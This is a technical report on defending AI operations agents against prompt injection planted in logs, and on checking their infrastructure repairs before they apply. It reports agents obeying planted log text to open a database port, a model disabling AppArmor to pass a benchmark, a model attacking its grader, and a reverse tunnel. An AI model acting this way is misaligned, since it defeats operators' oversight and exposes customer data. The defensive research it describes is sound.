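Injection filters perform badly on text like this. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detected none of the planted text in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, and only one of Shah's 32 attacks. Google's Model Armor detected none of the 32. Shah found that the filters did recognise the same commands without the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and error codes seem to hide the commands.

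Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) report a much better figure in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Their filter, which uses a language model to inspect each message, caught 94.5% of 200 malicious entries and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless ones. But they built the malicious entries from general collections of jailbreak prompts, which are mostly requests for harmful content. A malicious entry containing plausible advice about a firewall would be harder to spot. The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which an operations agent could probably tolerate.

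Another approach is to give the model separate fields instead of raw text and mark which ones outsiders can fill. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the provider's facts, such as the identity behind a request, from text the client supplied. They would also shorten the client's text and keep it away from the code that links events. Their prototype links events using only the provider's facts but does not implement the rest.

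Pandey and Bhujang tested a simple version of labelled fields. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%, but attacks that imitated log structure still misled the model in 75% of summaries. Labelling leaves the attacker's text in the input, so the defence depends on the model disregarding it. Also restricting the model to a fixed set of answers lowered the average further, to 11.8%. This restriction prevents unexpected output, but the model can still choose the wrong answer. On alert classification, attacks that claimed false authority succeeded more often with restricted answers (33%) than with labelled fields alone (15%).

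### Replacing untrusted text

Sanitisation removes the attacker's sentence before the model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which first puts a unique marker in requests to the application, then searches the telemetry for the marker to learn which fields outsiders can fill. Before the agent reads an entry, the system replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as User#12. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still consult the original logs.

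None of the repeated attacks succeeded against AIOpsShield. This was almost assured, though, because the setup used the same probing program as the attack and had already found the fields the attack would use. A determined attacker might find a field that the program missed. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that some logs may have too little structure for AIOpsShield to locate the untrusted part, and that it does not protect against a compromised tool, as in the Amazon case.

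Sanitisation barely affected the agent's normal work. The agent solved 17 of 36 benchmark runs with it and 18 without. However, the 12 tasks covered only two faults, a missing database user and a wrong port, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If an unusual customer name crashed the shop's checkout page, the agent would need to see the name to diagnose the crash.

### A fixed list of actions

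The defences so far try to protect the agent's judgment, and a fixed list of actions limits what the agent can do when that fails. In the system by Koutidis and colleagues, the model picks one of six actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies the target. An ordinary program then checks the target's format and builds the command, which the model can't write itself.

Koutidis and colleagues tried three simulated intrusions, in which the model proposed 41 actions. All waited for manual approval and none ran. Thirty-six correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. One named the wrong target in the wrong format, so the program would have rejected it. In the other four, the attacker was abusing a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address instead of disabling the account. The researchers count this as a contained failure because the action was on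 the list, but an attacker could log in from another address.

A list of permitted actions like this one blocks invented commands and code from outsiders. Like the approved list in the system by Yang and colleagues, it doesn't stop a permitted action with a harmful target. A format check wouldn't catch 0.0.0.0/0, which is a valid address range that covers every IPv4 address. An attacker could also get the agent to block the shop's own application servers, which would cause an outage. A longer list that includes repairs such as patches and rollbacks gives the attacker more actions to choose from.

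Even commands for reading files can be risky. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that its coding tools had prompt injection problems involving commands such as find and grep, which the tools could run without confirmation. Both commands normally just search, but find can also launch other programs.

### A second source of evidence

An operator could require the agent to confirm its diagnosis from a second source before it changes anything. None of these studies tested such a rule, and its value depends on whether the attacker can influence both sources. Consulting more telemetry is not enough. In the run that Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail, the agent read several measurements, then the logs, then the request traces, and still recommended the attacker's repair. The flood of failed requests had raised the error count, so the measurements seemed to support the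 planted explanation.

The second source should therefore be one that outsiders can't write to, such as the provider's list of running servers or the record of recent deployments. It also has to support the repair, not just confirm the fault. In the shop's real outage, the time-outs would confirm that the firewall was blocking the application, but they wouldn't contradict planted advice to open the port to everyone. The list of running servers would contradict that advice, because it shows which address range the application now uses.

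## Checking a change before it is applied

Suppose the online shop's agent can no longer change the firewall directly. It has to write its repair into the Terraform file, and a delivery pipeline checks the file before applying it. The agent repeats its earlier mistake and writes a rule that would let any address (0.0.0.0/0) reach the database on port 5432.

The table shows how several checks would handle that edit and two other bad edits discussed earlier, one that allows both halves of the internet as separate ranges and one that deletes the rule.

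| Check | Source is 0.0.0.0/0 | Sources are 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax validation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scanner rule for remote login ports | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scanner rule against the text 0.0.0.0/0 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The shop's own rule that only approved ranges may reach port 5432 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Proof that the internet cannot reach port 5432 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
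| Proof that the application servers can reach port 5432 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

### Syntax and scanner rules

Syntax validation checks whether Terraform can parse the file, and all three edits pass. In Chauhan's tests, every repaired Terraform file parsed, including the many that still had the flaw the scanner had reported.

A valid file can also fail when Terraform applies it. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* presents Zodiac, a tool that collects the cloud provider's requirements so that a pipeline can test for them earlier. This prevents failed deployments, but it wouldn't help the shop, whose open port deploys without error.

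Fixing syntax may carry a small security risk. Under the inclusive count, Agyekum and Santos found a security regression in 28.1% of repair steps that made an invalid file valid, compared with 23.3% of steps between two valid versions. The difference was not significant under their strict count.

Scanners look for unsafe settings, but many open-port rules cover only particular ports. Aqua Security's *Security groups should not allow unrestricted ingress to SSH or RDP* documents a high-severity Trivy rule for ports 22 and 3389, which administrators use for remote login. Tenable's *6.3 Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0* describes a similar control from the Center for Internet Security. A rule in Checkov's index covers port 22 alone. None of these rules covers port 5432, so a team that relied on them would let the shop's edit through. Each scanner has many other rules, and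 a team should find out which of them, if any, covers its database port.

Datadog's *AWS EC2 instance security groups should not allow unrestricted access to ports* does list 5432 among its high-risk ports. The rule also checks that the server has a public address and sits in a public part of the network, which should reduce false alarms. However, it applies to virtual servers and their network interfaces, so it suits a running system better than a proposed file. Datadog's *DB security group with public scope* describes a rule for Ansible files that treats 0.0.0.0/0 as critical whatever the port. An equivalent rule for Terraform would stop the shop's agent, but it would also flag a public website, which has to accept visitors from everywhere.

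When a scanner does have a suitable rule, its feedback helps a lot with this kind of flaw. In Chauhan's benchmark, three models each tried to repair six Terraform files that exposed something to the public. With one attempt and only a general request to fix the file, 3 of the 18 repairs succeeded. With the rule's name, scanner feedback and up to two retries, 17 succeeded, at least by Checkov's own test.

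Agyekum and Santos suggest another warning sign that is easy to compute: the number of checks that appear, disappear or change their result between two versions of a file. Steps with a strict regression averaged 11.55 such changes, compared with 2.38 for other steps. Part of this gap is true by definition, because a regression is itself a changed result. The measure may flag a sweeping rewrite, but the shop's one-line edit would barely change the count.

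### Rules on the computed plan

An organisation can also write its own requirements as small programs that the pipeline runs on every change, a practice called policy as code. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source tool, checks structured data, including Terraform's plan, against these rules.

It is often better to test the plan than the file. A file may give the allowed source range as a variable whose value is set elsewhere, perhaps in another team's module. The plan contains the actual range, unless Terraform can't determine it until the apply step. The plan also lists the old value next to the new one.

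The shop could require every source with access to port 5432 to be inside 10.0.1.0/24 or 10.0.2.0/24, a list of approved ranges that a general-purpose scanner doesn't have. This rule would accept the narrow repair and reject 0.0.0.0/0 and the two half-internet ranges, because none of them fits inside an approved range.

The check must cover the different ways a firewall rule can allow access to port 5432. The rule may open a range that includes it, such as 5000 to 6000, or allow all protocols instead of only TCP. Its source may be ::/0, which covers every IPv6 address, or another security group. If the check omits one of these cases, an unsafe change of that type will pass.

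The approved list also has to be current. On the evening of the outage, a check against a list with only the old range would have rejected the correct repair too, and the shop would have stayed offline until someone updated the list. If the agent could update the list itself, it could approve its own changes, so the list should be somewhere the agent can't write to.

Alsaid and colleagues recommend two rules for checking the Terraform plans of repairs made by language models. If a repair touches permissions or networks, the pipeline should compare the plans from before and after it, and reject the repair if Terraform cannot produce a plan. The pipeline should also count the wildcards in each repair's plan and hold the repair for review if there are any.

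Both rules would stop many harmless repairs. Most of Gemini's repairs in the researchers' main test produced no plan, often because of missing dependencies. A real pipeline therefore needs those dependencies and enough cloud access to compute a plan. The wildcard rule would also hold a repair over an old wildcard the model never touched. Counting only new wildcards would avoid this, but it would miss the surviving wildcards that Alsaid and colleagues set out to find. A count of asterisks would not flag 0.0.0.0/0, so the shop would still need its address rule.

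Plan rules only check changes that go through Terraform. If an agent can also send commands directly to AWS, the changes it makes that way produce no plan for the pipeline to test. The operator has to remove that permission and make the pipeline apply the exact plan it checked.

### Errors during the update itself

Passing these checks does not guarantee that the update will go as planned, because the tool that applies it may have bugs. In *Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Updates with LLM Agents*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe TerraFault, a system for finding bugs in the update logic of tools such as Terraform. It does not check the agent's work, though Agyekum and Santos's description of it as finding bugs in infrastructure updates through "plan-level diffs" could suggest that it does. Xiang, Yang and colleagues argue that developers test these tools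 thoroughly for first deployments but much less well for later changes, when a user adds or removes resources in a running system. Their early prototype found bugs even in simple updates.

TerraFault would not flag the shop's open port, since Terraform would be doing what the file declares. TerraFault's results matter for the other checks, which all depend on Terraform carrying out the plan correctly.

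The order of the steps can also create a hole. Suppose the shop wants to remove the database's public address and, in the same update, let every machine on its private network connect. An engineer writes 0.0.0.0/0 as the source, reasoning that without a public address only machines with a private route can get in. The firewall keeps outsiders out before the update, and the lack of a public address keeps them out afterward. But if Terraform opens the firewall first, the database is exposed until it removes the address.

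*Analyzing Infrastructure as Code to Prevent Intra-update Sniping Vulnerabilities* (Lepiller, 2021) presents a tool for this problem that estimates the lowest level of security each resource could have at any point during the update. If this is lower than intended, the tool reports a potential vulnerability and suggests a dependency that forces the steps into a safe order. In the shop, the dependency would make Terraform remove the public address before opening the firewall. Checking only the final configuration would miss the problem.

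### Turning access into a formula

A scanner looks for known bad patterns. Automated reasoning tools instead translate a configuration into a logical formula and search for any request or connection that breaks a stated requirement. If none exists, the requirement is proved to hold in every case the formula covers. AWS has published descriptions of three such tools.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, which analyses permission policies. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, is a method for deciding whether any values can make a formula true when it contains things like numbers and text. For Zelkova, the main unknowns are who makes a request, which action they want, and on which resource. A statement in the policy becomes a condition on these unknowns, and the whole policy becomes:

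access = (allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

Zelkova can then compare two policies, A and B, by searching for a request that A allows and B refuses. If there is none, A is no more permissive than B. A pipeline could compare the proposed policy with the current one in this way and hold any change that gives someone new access.

The comparison would also expose the wildcard left in place in the repair experiments. The new policy still allows every request that the old one allowed, so Zelkova could not report it as less permissive, even if the added statement looked careful.

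Some differences between policies are hard to spot by reading them. Backes and colleagues compare two policies meant to let anyone send messages to a queue, provided the messages come from a particular source. One policy adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, so the source is checked only if the request includes one. A request with no source therefore passes, which leaves the queue open to everyone. Zelkova detects the problem because it translates the exact meaning of the condition into a formula.

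In a sample of one million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every change. It returns "unknown" if it times out or encounters a feature it can't handle. A pipeline should treat "unknown" as a failed check.

Zelkova checks permission policies, so it would not catch the shop's open port, which is set by a firewall rule. Backes, Bayless and colleagues describe a suitable tool, Tiros, in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*. Tiros combines a logical description of how AWS networks behave with a snapshot of one customer's network to answer questions such as whether the internet can reach any server on a given port.

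One of its methods represents the network as a graph. In the shop, a connection from outside must pass from the internet through a gateway and the database's part of the network to the database itself. Each link has conditions on the packet's source, destination, protocol and port. Under the old firewall rule, the last link accepts only private source addresses from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255, so no packet from the public internet qualifies. With 0.0.0.0/0, the link accepts any source address, and the solver finds a path.

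The two half-internet ranges, 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, give the same result because together they cover every IPv4 address. The first contains all addresses whose first bit is 0, and the second contains all those whose first bit is 1. Tiros would also show that a database without a public route is unreachable from the internet, even if its firewall rule allows traffic from anywhere. A text-matching scanner would get both cases wrong.

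Tiros does all this without sending any packets. On 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018, one of its solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds and a maximum of 2.6 seconds. Artificial networks with very many possible paths were harder. The same solver needed almost an hour for one with 10,000 servers, which a different solver finished in 81 seconds.

AWS customers can use Tiros through Amazon Inspector, a service that checks their networks for six kinds of reachability. Checking a change before it is applied requires a snapshot that describes the network as it would be afterwards. AWS built such a system with Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund. Bridgewater uses it to prove that new network designs contain no path for leaking data before deploying them.

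### What the proofs leave out

Someone has to choose the requirements a change is checked against. If the shop requires only that the internet cannot reach port 5432, deleting the firewall rule passes the check, even though it also cuts off the application servers. The shop also has to require that those servers can connect, and only the narrow repair meets both requirements.

A check for public access needs an exact definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) reports that AWS identifies the accounts, networks or users that a policy trusts, and considers the policy public if it grants access beyond a small set of them. This definition works poorly for IP address ranges, because if each address counts as a separate trusted party, a policy can look public even when all its addresses belong to one company.

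Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that the third tool, IAM Access Analyzer, reports who has access rather than whether a policy is correct, so customers don't have to define a correct policy. Listing every permitted request is impossible, since there are 2¹²⁸ IPv6 addresses alone. The tool therefore starts with one category that contains all requests and divides it only where a narrower category describes the access better.

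Their example policy has one statement that allows requests from network A or network B, and another that allows requests from organisation 2. A third statement blocks network B for everyone except organisation 1. The tool reduces this to three findings:

- requests from network A
- requests from organisation 2
- requests from network B by organisation 1

Together, the three findings cover every request that the policy allows, so a customer who accepts them all has not overlooked anyone with access. The second finding is slightly too broad, because organisation 2 can't get in through network B, but overstating access is safer than missing some of it.

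The customer still has to decide whether the access described in each finding is intended. Access Analyzer can report that an outside company has access to the shop's backups, but not whether the shop still employs that company. As Backes and colleagues describe it, the tool reruns its analysis after a policy changes, so unintended access may already be live when the finding appears.

A proof also covers only what its model contains. Tiros can show that a stranger can't reach the database over the network, but not that the database password is strong, that the software has no flaws, or that nobody has stolen an engineer's key. The network snapshot it checks goes out of date as soon as someone changes the network by hand.

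### A trial in a digital twin

None of these checks shows whether a repair will disturb other services. An operator can find out by trying the repair on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the running system. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which tests a repair this way during an outage and then decides whether it may run without human involvement.

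A language model receives a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on one another, and recent measurements. It proposes several repairs, ranked by preference, from five permitted types, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration. GuardedAct tries each one on simple stand-ins for the real services, which replay the last five minutes of measurements. It follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds and computes the blast radius, B:

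B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s|a)

Here, a is the proposed repair, and the sum includes every service s within three steps of the target on the map. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1. The value p(s|a) is the fraction of the simulated time during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

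Suppose restarting one of the shop's services would degrade the checkout (weight 0.8) for half the simulated minute and the product catalogue (weight 0.5) for a fifth of it. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

GuardedAct converts this to a score called rollback confidence, RC:

RC = 1 − (B/Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered for the current incident. The value r, from 0 to 1, measures how easily an operator can undo that type of repair. With the default threshold, a repair runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person.

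If the worst candidate has a blast radius of 1.0, B/Bmax for the restart is 0.5. A restart has an r of 0.10, so its score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and a person has to review it. The threshold sets a different limit for each type of repair.

| Type of repair | r | Runs automatically if B/Bmax is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 1 (always) |
| Limiting the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
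| Shifting traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Draining traffic from a service | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network with 30 running components. They injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each. They measured collateral damage as the share of previously healthy services that got worse after the repair.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Five repair types, no twin | GuardedAct |
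|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

More than half of the fall in collateral damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%, came from restricting the model to five types of repair. The twin and the gate account for the rest, but they add about eight seconds per repair and require a person's attention for a third of repairs. The model was roughly as capable as GPT-4, so a current model acting directly might cause less collateral damage than 25.6%.

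Some of the other results are hard to reconcile. Removing the gate lowered the recovery rate by 14 to 20 percentage points, yet lowering the threshold to 0.3, which sent only 5% of repairs to a person, raised it to 94%. Compared with that setting, removing the gate would affect only the remaining 5% of repairs, which seems far too few to explain the drop.

### Flaws in the rollback score

A more serious problem is that, under the table of limits, a configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, because B/Bmax is never more than 1. If a rollback is the only candidate, B equals Bmax by definition and the score is exactly 0.90, however much damage the twin predicts. Cai and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, and no rollback would have gone to a person at any of them. GuardedAct also labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with 50 past incidents,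 but the decision formula does not use the label.

Dividing by the worst current candidate distorts the other scores too. Take the restart with a blast radius of 0.5:

| Blast radius of the worst candidate | Score of the restart | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the restart itself) | 0.10 | Goes to a person |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | Goes to a person |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | Runs automatically |

The restart is equally risky in all three rows. It passes the check in the last one only because the model also suggested a much worse action. Using a fixed value for Bmax, such as the largest blast radius in past incidents, would remove this effect.

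For security, the main weakness is that the blast radius, B, measures only slow responses and errors. Opening the shop's database port causes neither. If the twin modelled the firewall at all, it would predict fewer errors and a blast radius of zero. The change would then get the best possible score, 1, as long as another candidate had a higher blast radius.

GuardedAct's five repair types do not include editing a firewall rule, but a rollback can have the same effect. Suppose the shop discovers the open port and narrows the source to 10.0.2.0/24. A week later, a faulty release slows the website down, and the agent proposes restoring a configuration from before the correction. The website recovers in the twin, and the rollback runs automatically. The rollback also restores the source range 0.0.0.0/0, which GuardedAct's measurements would not reveal. A high r is also misleading, since data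 leaked in the meantime stays leaked even if the rollback is reversed.

The operator could prevent this by running the access checks on the version that a rollback would restore. An old configuration may predate several security fixes, so it needs the same checks as a new one.

### Separate limits for separate risks

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, propose a method that avoids some of these flaws. It estimates three risks for each repair and gives each one its own limit:

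- the blast radius, averaged over all services
- the chance that a rollback of the repair would fail
- the uncertainty, measured by how much five prediction models disagree about the outcome

A repair that exceeds any one limit can't run automatically. In GuardedAct's formula, a high r can cancel out a large blast radius, which is why every rollback passes. With separate limits, a rollback that would disrupt too many services fails even if it is easy to undo. The blast radius also doesn't depend on the model's other suggestions.

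In one of the paper's cases, a network fault cuts off a payment service. The usual repair is to restart the service, but that could corrupt payments in progress and affect six other services.

| Repair | Blast radius | Difficulty of reversal | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.38 | Rejected, since the limit for reversal is 0.55 |
| Drain its connections | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.31 | Runs, and the service recovers in 52 seconds |

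Dai and colleagues trained and tested the method on 8,320 recorded decisions from a sample train-booking system with 41 services. When each automated method was set to consult people in around 34% of cases, repairs failed or made things worse in 11.4% of cases with the new method and 13.8% with the next best. The new method's rate was 11.2% when it passed 36.5% of decisions to a person, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook. That comparison is less fair because the runbook never referred decisions to anyone, and incidents that a person resolved count as successes.

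Dai and colleagues describe the operator's limit on bad repairs as a hard requirement, but the system did not always meet it. The measured rate was 11.2% with a 10% limit and 7.8% with a 5% limit. They acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee, because it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones.

The system also consults people less when they are busy. At a high workload it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. This saves people's attention for ambiguous cases, but engineers are also busy during a large outage, so the agent would act alone most often during the worst incidents.

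This method would also miss the restored database port. It was trained to recognize damage from slow responses, errors and overloaded services in the minute after each repair. A rollback that reopened the port would score low on all three risks, because the website recovers, the operator can reverse the change, and the models were trained on many successful rollbacks. Nobody has tested a fourth limit, on who gains access, but it would fit this design, and low scores on the other risks could not cancel it out.

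To apply such a limit, the system would have to know which version a rollback restores. Dai and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their method chooses from 12 fixed repairs and can't yet judge details such as the exact version. In the shop, that version determines whether the database is open to the internet.

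## Testing an agent before it is allowed to act alone

A trial in a digital twin predicts the effects of one proposed repair. Before letting an agent work without approval, an operator also needs to know how often it makes a bad change across many different faults. The usual test is to break a copy of the system on purpose and let the agent repair it.

### How a test run works

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a typical design:

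1. The test program installs a sample application, such as a small social network, and sends it simulated user traffic.
2. It introduces a fault, for example by setting the wrong network port on the service that handles user accounts.
3. The agent investigates with ordinary logs, measurements and commands, then submits a written diagnosis.
4. The agent repairs the system and reports that it has finished.
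5. The test program checks whether the fault is gone and the application works again.

AIOpsLab, an earlier benchmark from Microsoft and several universities, splits each incident into tasks (noticing the fault, locating it, explaining it and repairing it) and scores each one separately. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) reported overall scores of 59.3% for an agent called Flash and 55.9% for ReAct, a simple design that alternates reasoning with tool calls. Newer agents do better on this kind of problem. An agent called Stratus, when running Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83.3% of the 34 problems that SREGym reuses from AIOpsLab and ITBench, a similar benchmark.

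SREGym has 90 problems, and the agent has to handle each incident from start to finish. Some faults, such as disk errors, occur below the application.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

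When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. The agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they found.

Agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 62% of the faults it misdiagnosed. Sometimes it noticed that the fault remained and revised its diagnosis, and sometimes it applied a familiar fix for the symptom. Opening a database port to every address is such a fix, because it restores the connection whatever address range the application uses.

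### What a recovery score leaves out

If the online shop's outage were a test problem, the agent's unsafe repair would probably pass under any of these scoring rules.

| Benchmark | When a repair counts as successful |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is running |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared |
| MicroRemed | The measurement that the fault disturbed is back to normal |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |

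MicroRemed has the narrowest rule. According to Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) in *E2E-REME*, if the fault overloaded one service's processor, the benchmark checks only that service's processor use. They consider this a strength because it makes the verdict on that fault completely accurate, but the check does not cover anything else the agent changed. ITBench's rule is easy to satisfy without a real repair. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of the benchmark's 18 repair problems.

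A perfect score can hide a weakened safeguard, as happened in *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 tasks. One task is to set up a storage system on seven machines, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model with a perfect average over its three attempts. In one attempt, it switched off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, across the machines because a single AppArmor profile was blocking its work. The scored checks did not penalise this. Gao and colleagues discovered it only because they had a language model review the recorded commands.

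In InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical.

### A before-and-after security test

A test could catch the shop's open port by comparing the security settings before and after each run and failing the run if any protection has weakened without good reason.

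| What to record | How to measure it | Example of a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | List who may perform which operations on which resources | The application can now delete backups |
| Reachable ports | Analyse the network settings and try to connect from outside | A stranger can reach port 5432 |
| Encryption | Read the settings for disks, backups and connections | The database's disk is no longer encrypted |
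| Logging | List the active logs and alarms, then trigger a test event | The database no longer records logins |

The "before" record should describe the healthy system, before the fault is injected. If the fault deletes a firewall rule, the correct repair restores access that the broken system lacked, so a comparison with the broken system would wrongly fail the repair.

Some correct repairs add access that the healthy system did not have. The shop's application moved to new servers, so the database has to accept connections from 10.0.2.0/24 for the first time. Whoever writes the test therefore has to list in advance the access a correct repair may add. Any other weakening of security fails the run, even if the shop works.

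Comparing only the system's start and end states would miss an agent that opens the port to everyone, confirms that the connection works, and then narrows the rule. So the test should also keep the cloud provider's record of every change during the run, and record outgoing connections to catch a reverse tunnel like the one Alibaba's agent set up.

The replica needs the same protections as the live system, since an agent can't remove encryption that was never there. Before testing any agent, the operator can confirm that the scoring works by running three scripted repairs:

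- The narrow repair should pass.
- Doing nothing should fail because the shop stays offline.
- Opening the port to 0.0.0.0/0 should fail on security alone.

### The closest existing benchmark

None of the benchmarks above makes this full comparison, but *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It has 20 tasks on three realistic applications, and a run passes only if it satisfies two sets of checks. The outcome gate checks whether the service recovers under continuing traffic. The safety gate checks that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, that the agent changed only permitted settings, and that protected data and safeguards are intact. Fu and colleagues designed it to reject shortcuts such as granting overly broad permissions.

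They ran ten models at several reasoning levels, 3,000 runs in all.

| | Passed the safety gate | Failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Service recovered | 1,139 | 990 |
| Service did not recover | 246 | 625 |

The score would be 71% if only recovery counted, but it falls to 38% with both gates because almost half of the runs that restored service failed on safety. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its runs. Averaged over all reasoning levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%.

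Not all of the 990 runs created a security hole, because the safety gate also fails repairs that don't last and changes to settings unrelated to access, such as the time of a maintenance job. Fu and colleagues don't report how many of the failures gave someone new access. Three tasks start with faulty database permissions, which an agent could fix by granting too much access. In one of them, 66 of the 116 runs that restored service failed the safety gate, but the task also includes a fault in a job queue, which may explain some of those failures.

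Incident-Arena gives agents narrow permissions, so they can't make many of the mistakes possible in a real cloud account. An operator could keep its two gates and add the full security comparison to the safety gate.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without weakening security. If each run has the same chance *p* of a security failure and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

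*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete about 300 test runs without a failure about one time in twenty. If it then made 1,000 changes a year on the live system, about ten would be bad. For any large number of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the failure rate at which an agent would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record.

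| Independent runs with no failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Bad changes per 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Extra runs are affordable, but finding enough different faults to test is harder. GPT-6 Astra's runs in Incident-Arena cost an average of $3.28 each in model fees, so 3,000 runs would cost about $10,000, plus the cost of the servers.

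Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If an agent opens the port whenever it meets one fault, running that fault 15 times reveals the problem no better than running it once. Incident-Arena has 300 runs for most models, but they cover only 20 tasks. At the extreme, if an agent always behaves the same way on the same task, 300 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 20, and the bound rises from 1% to 14%.

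With 300 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score of 59.0% would extend from about 53% to 65%. But Fu and colleagues, who allow for the small number of tasks, give 43% to 74%. About 38 independent runs would produce an interval that wide, and 38 runs without a security failure would leave open a failure rate of up to 7.6%. This is only a rough guide, because security failures might cluster more or less than failed repairs do.

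Even the weaker bound applies only to faults like those tested. On SREGym's 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 17.9% of runs, compared with 63.7% on the problems from older benchmarks. These figures measure successful repairs, not security, but an agent that doesn't understand a fault seems more likely to try a drastic fix.

Real faults also overlap, while most tests inject one at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through about sixty faults in an hour. A ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the hour-long runs. The hour-long runs were unusually harsh, since the agent worked in turns of under two minutes and most faults disappeared within twelve minutes. The shorter runs also differed in other ways. Still, success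 on single faults is weak evidence that an agent can handle several at once.

An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that models can often recognise an evaluation. In an early version of their benchmark, Claude Opus 5 attacked the program that graded it instead of completing the task. Operators should keep the grading system out of the agent's reach and discard any run in which the agent finds it.

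### Graduated autonomy

An operator can widen an agent's authority in stages. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends increasing authority only after tests show recovery and acceptable side effects at the same level of authority. By that standard, good diagnoses don't qualify an agent to make changes. The following scheme would suit the shop.

| Stage | What the agent does | Requirement for entry |
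|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records the change it would make, but cannot make it | Passes an initial set of replica tests, including the security comparison |
| Suggestions | Proposes changes for a person to approve | Engineers find no unsafe change among its recorded proposals |
| Low-risk actions alone | Restarts servers and adds capacity | 300 varied replica runs using these actions, with no security failure |
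| Wider scope | Edits firewall rules within approved address ranges | 3,000 varied runs with no security failure, and a separate program that blocks other ranges |

The thresholds for letting an agent act alone are a matter of judgment. Firewall edits have a stricter threshold because a mistake can expose every customer record. The operator should approve each type of action separately, since a thousand safe restarts are not evidence that the agent will edit firewall rules safely.

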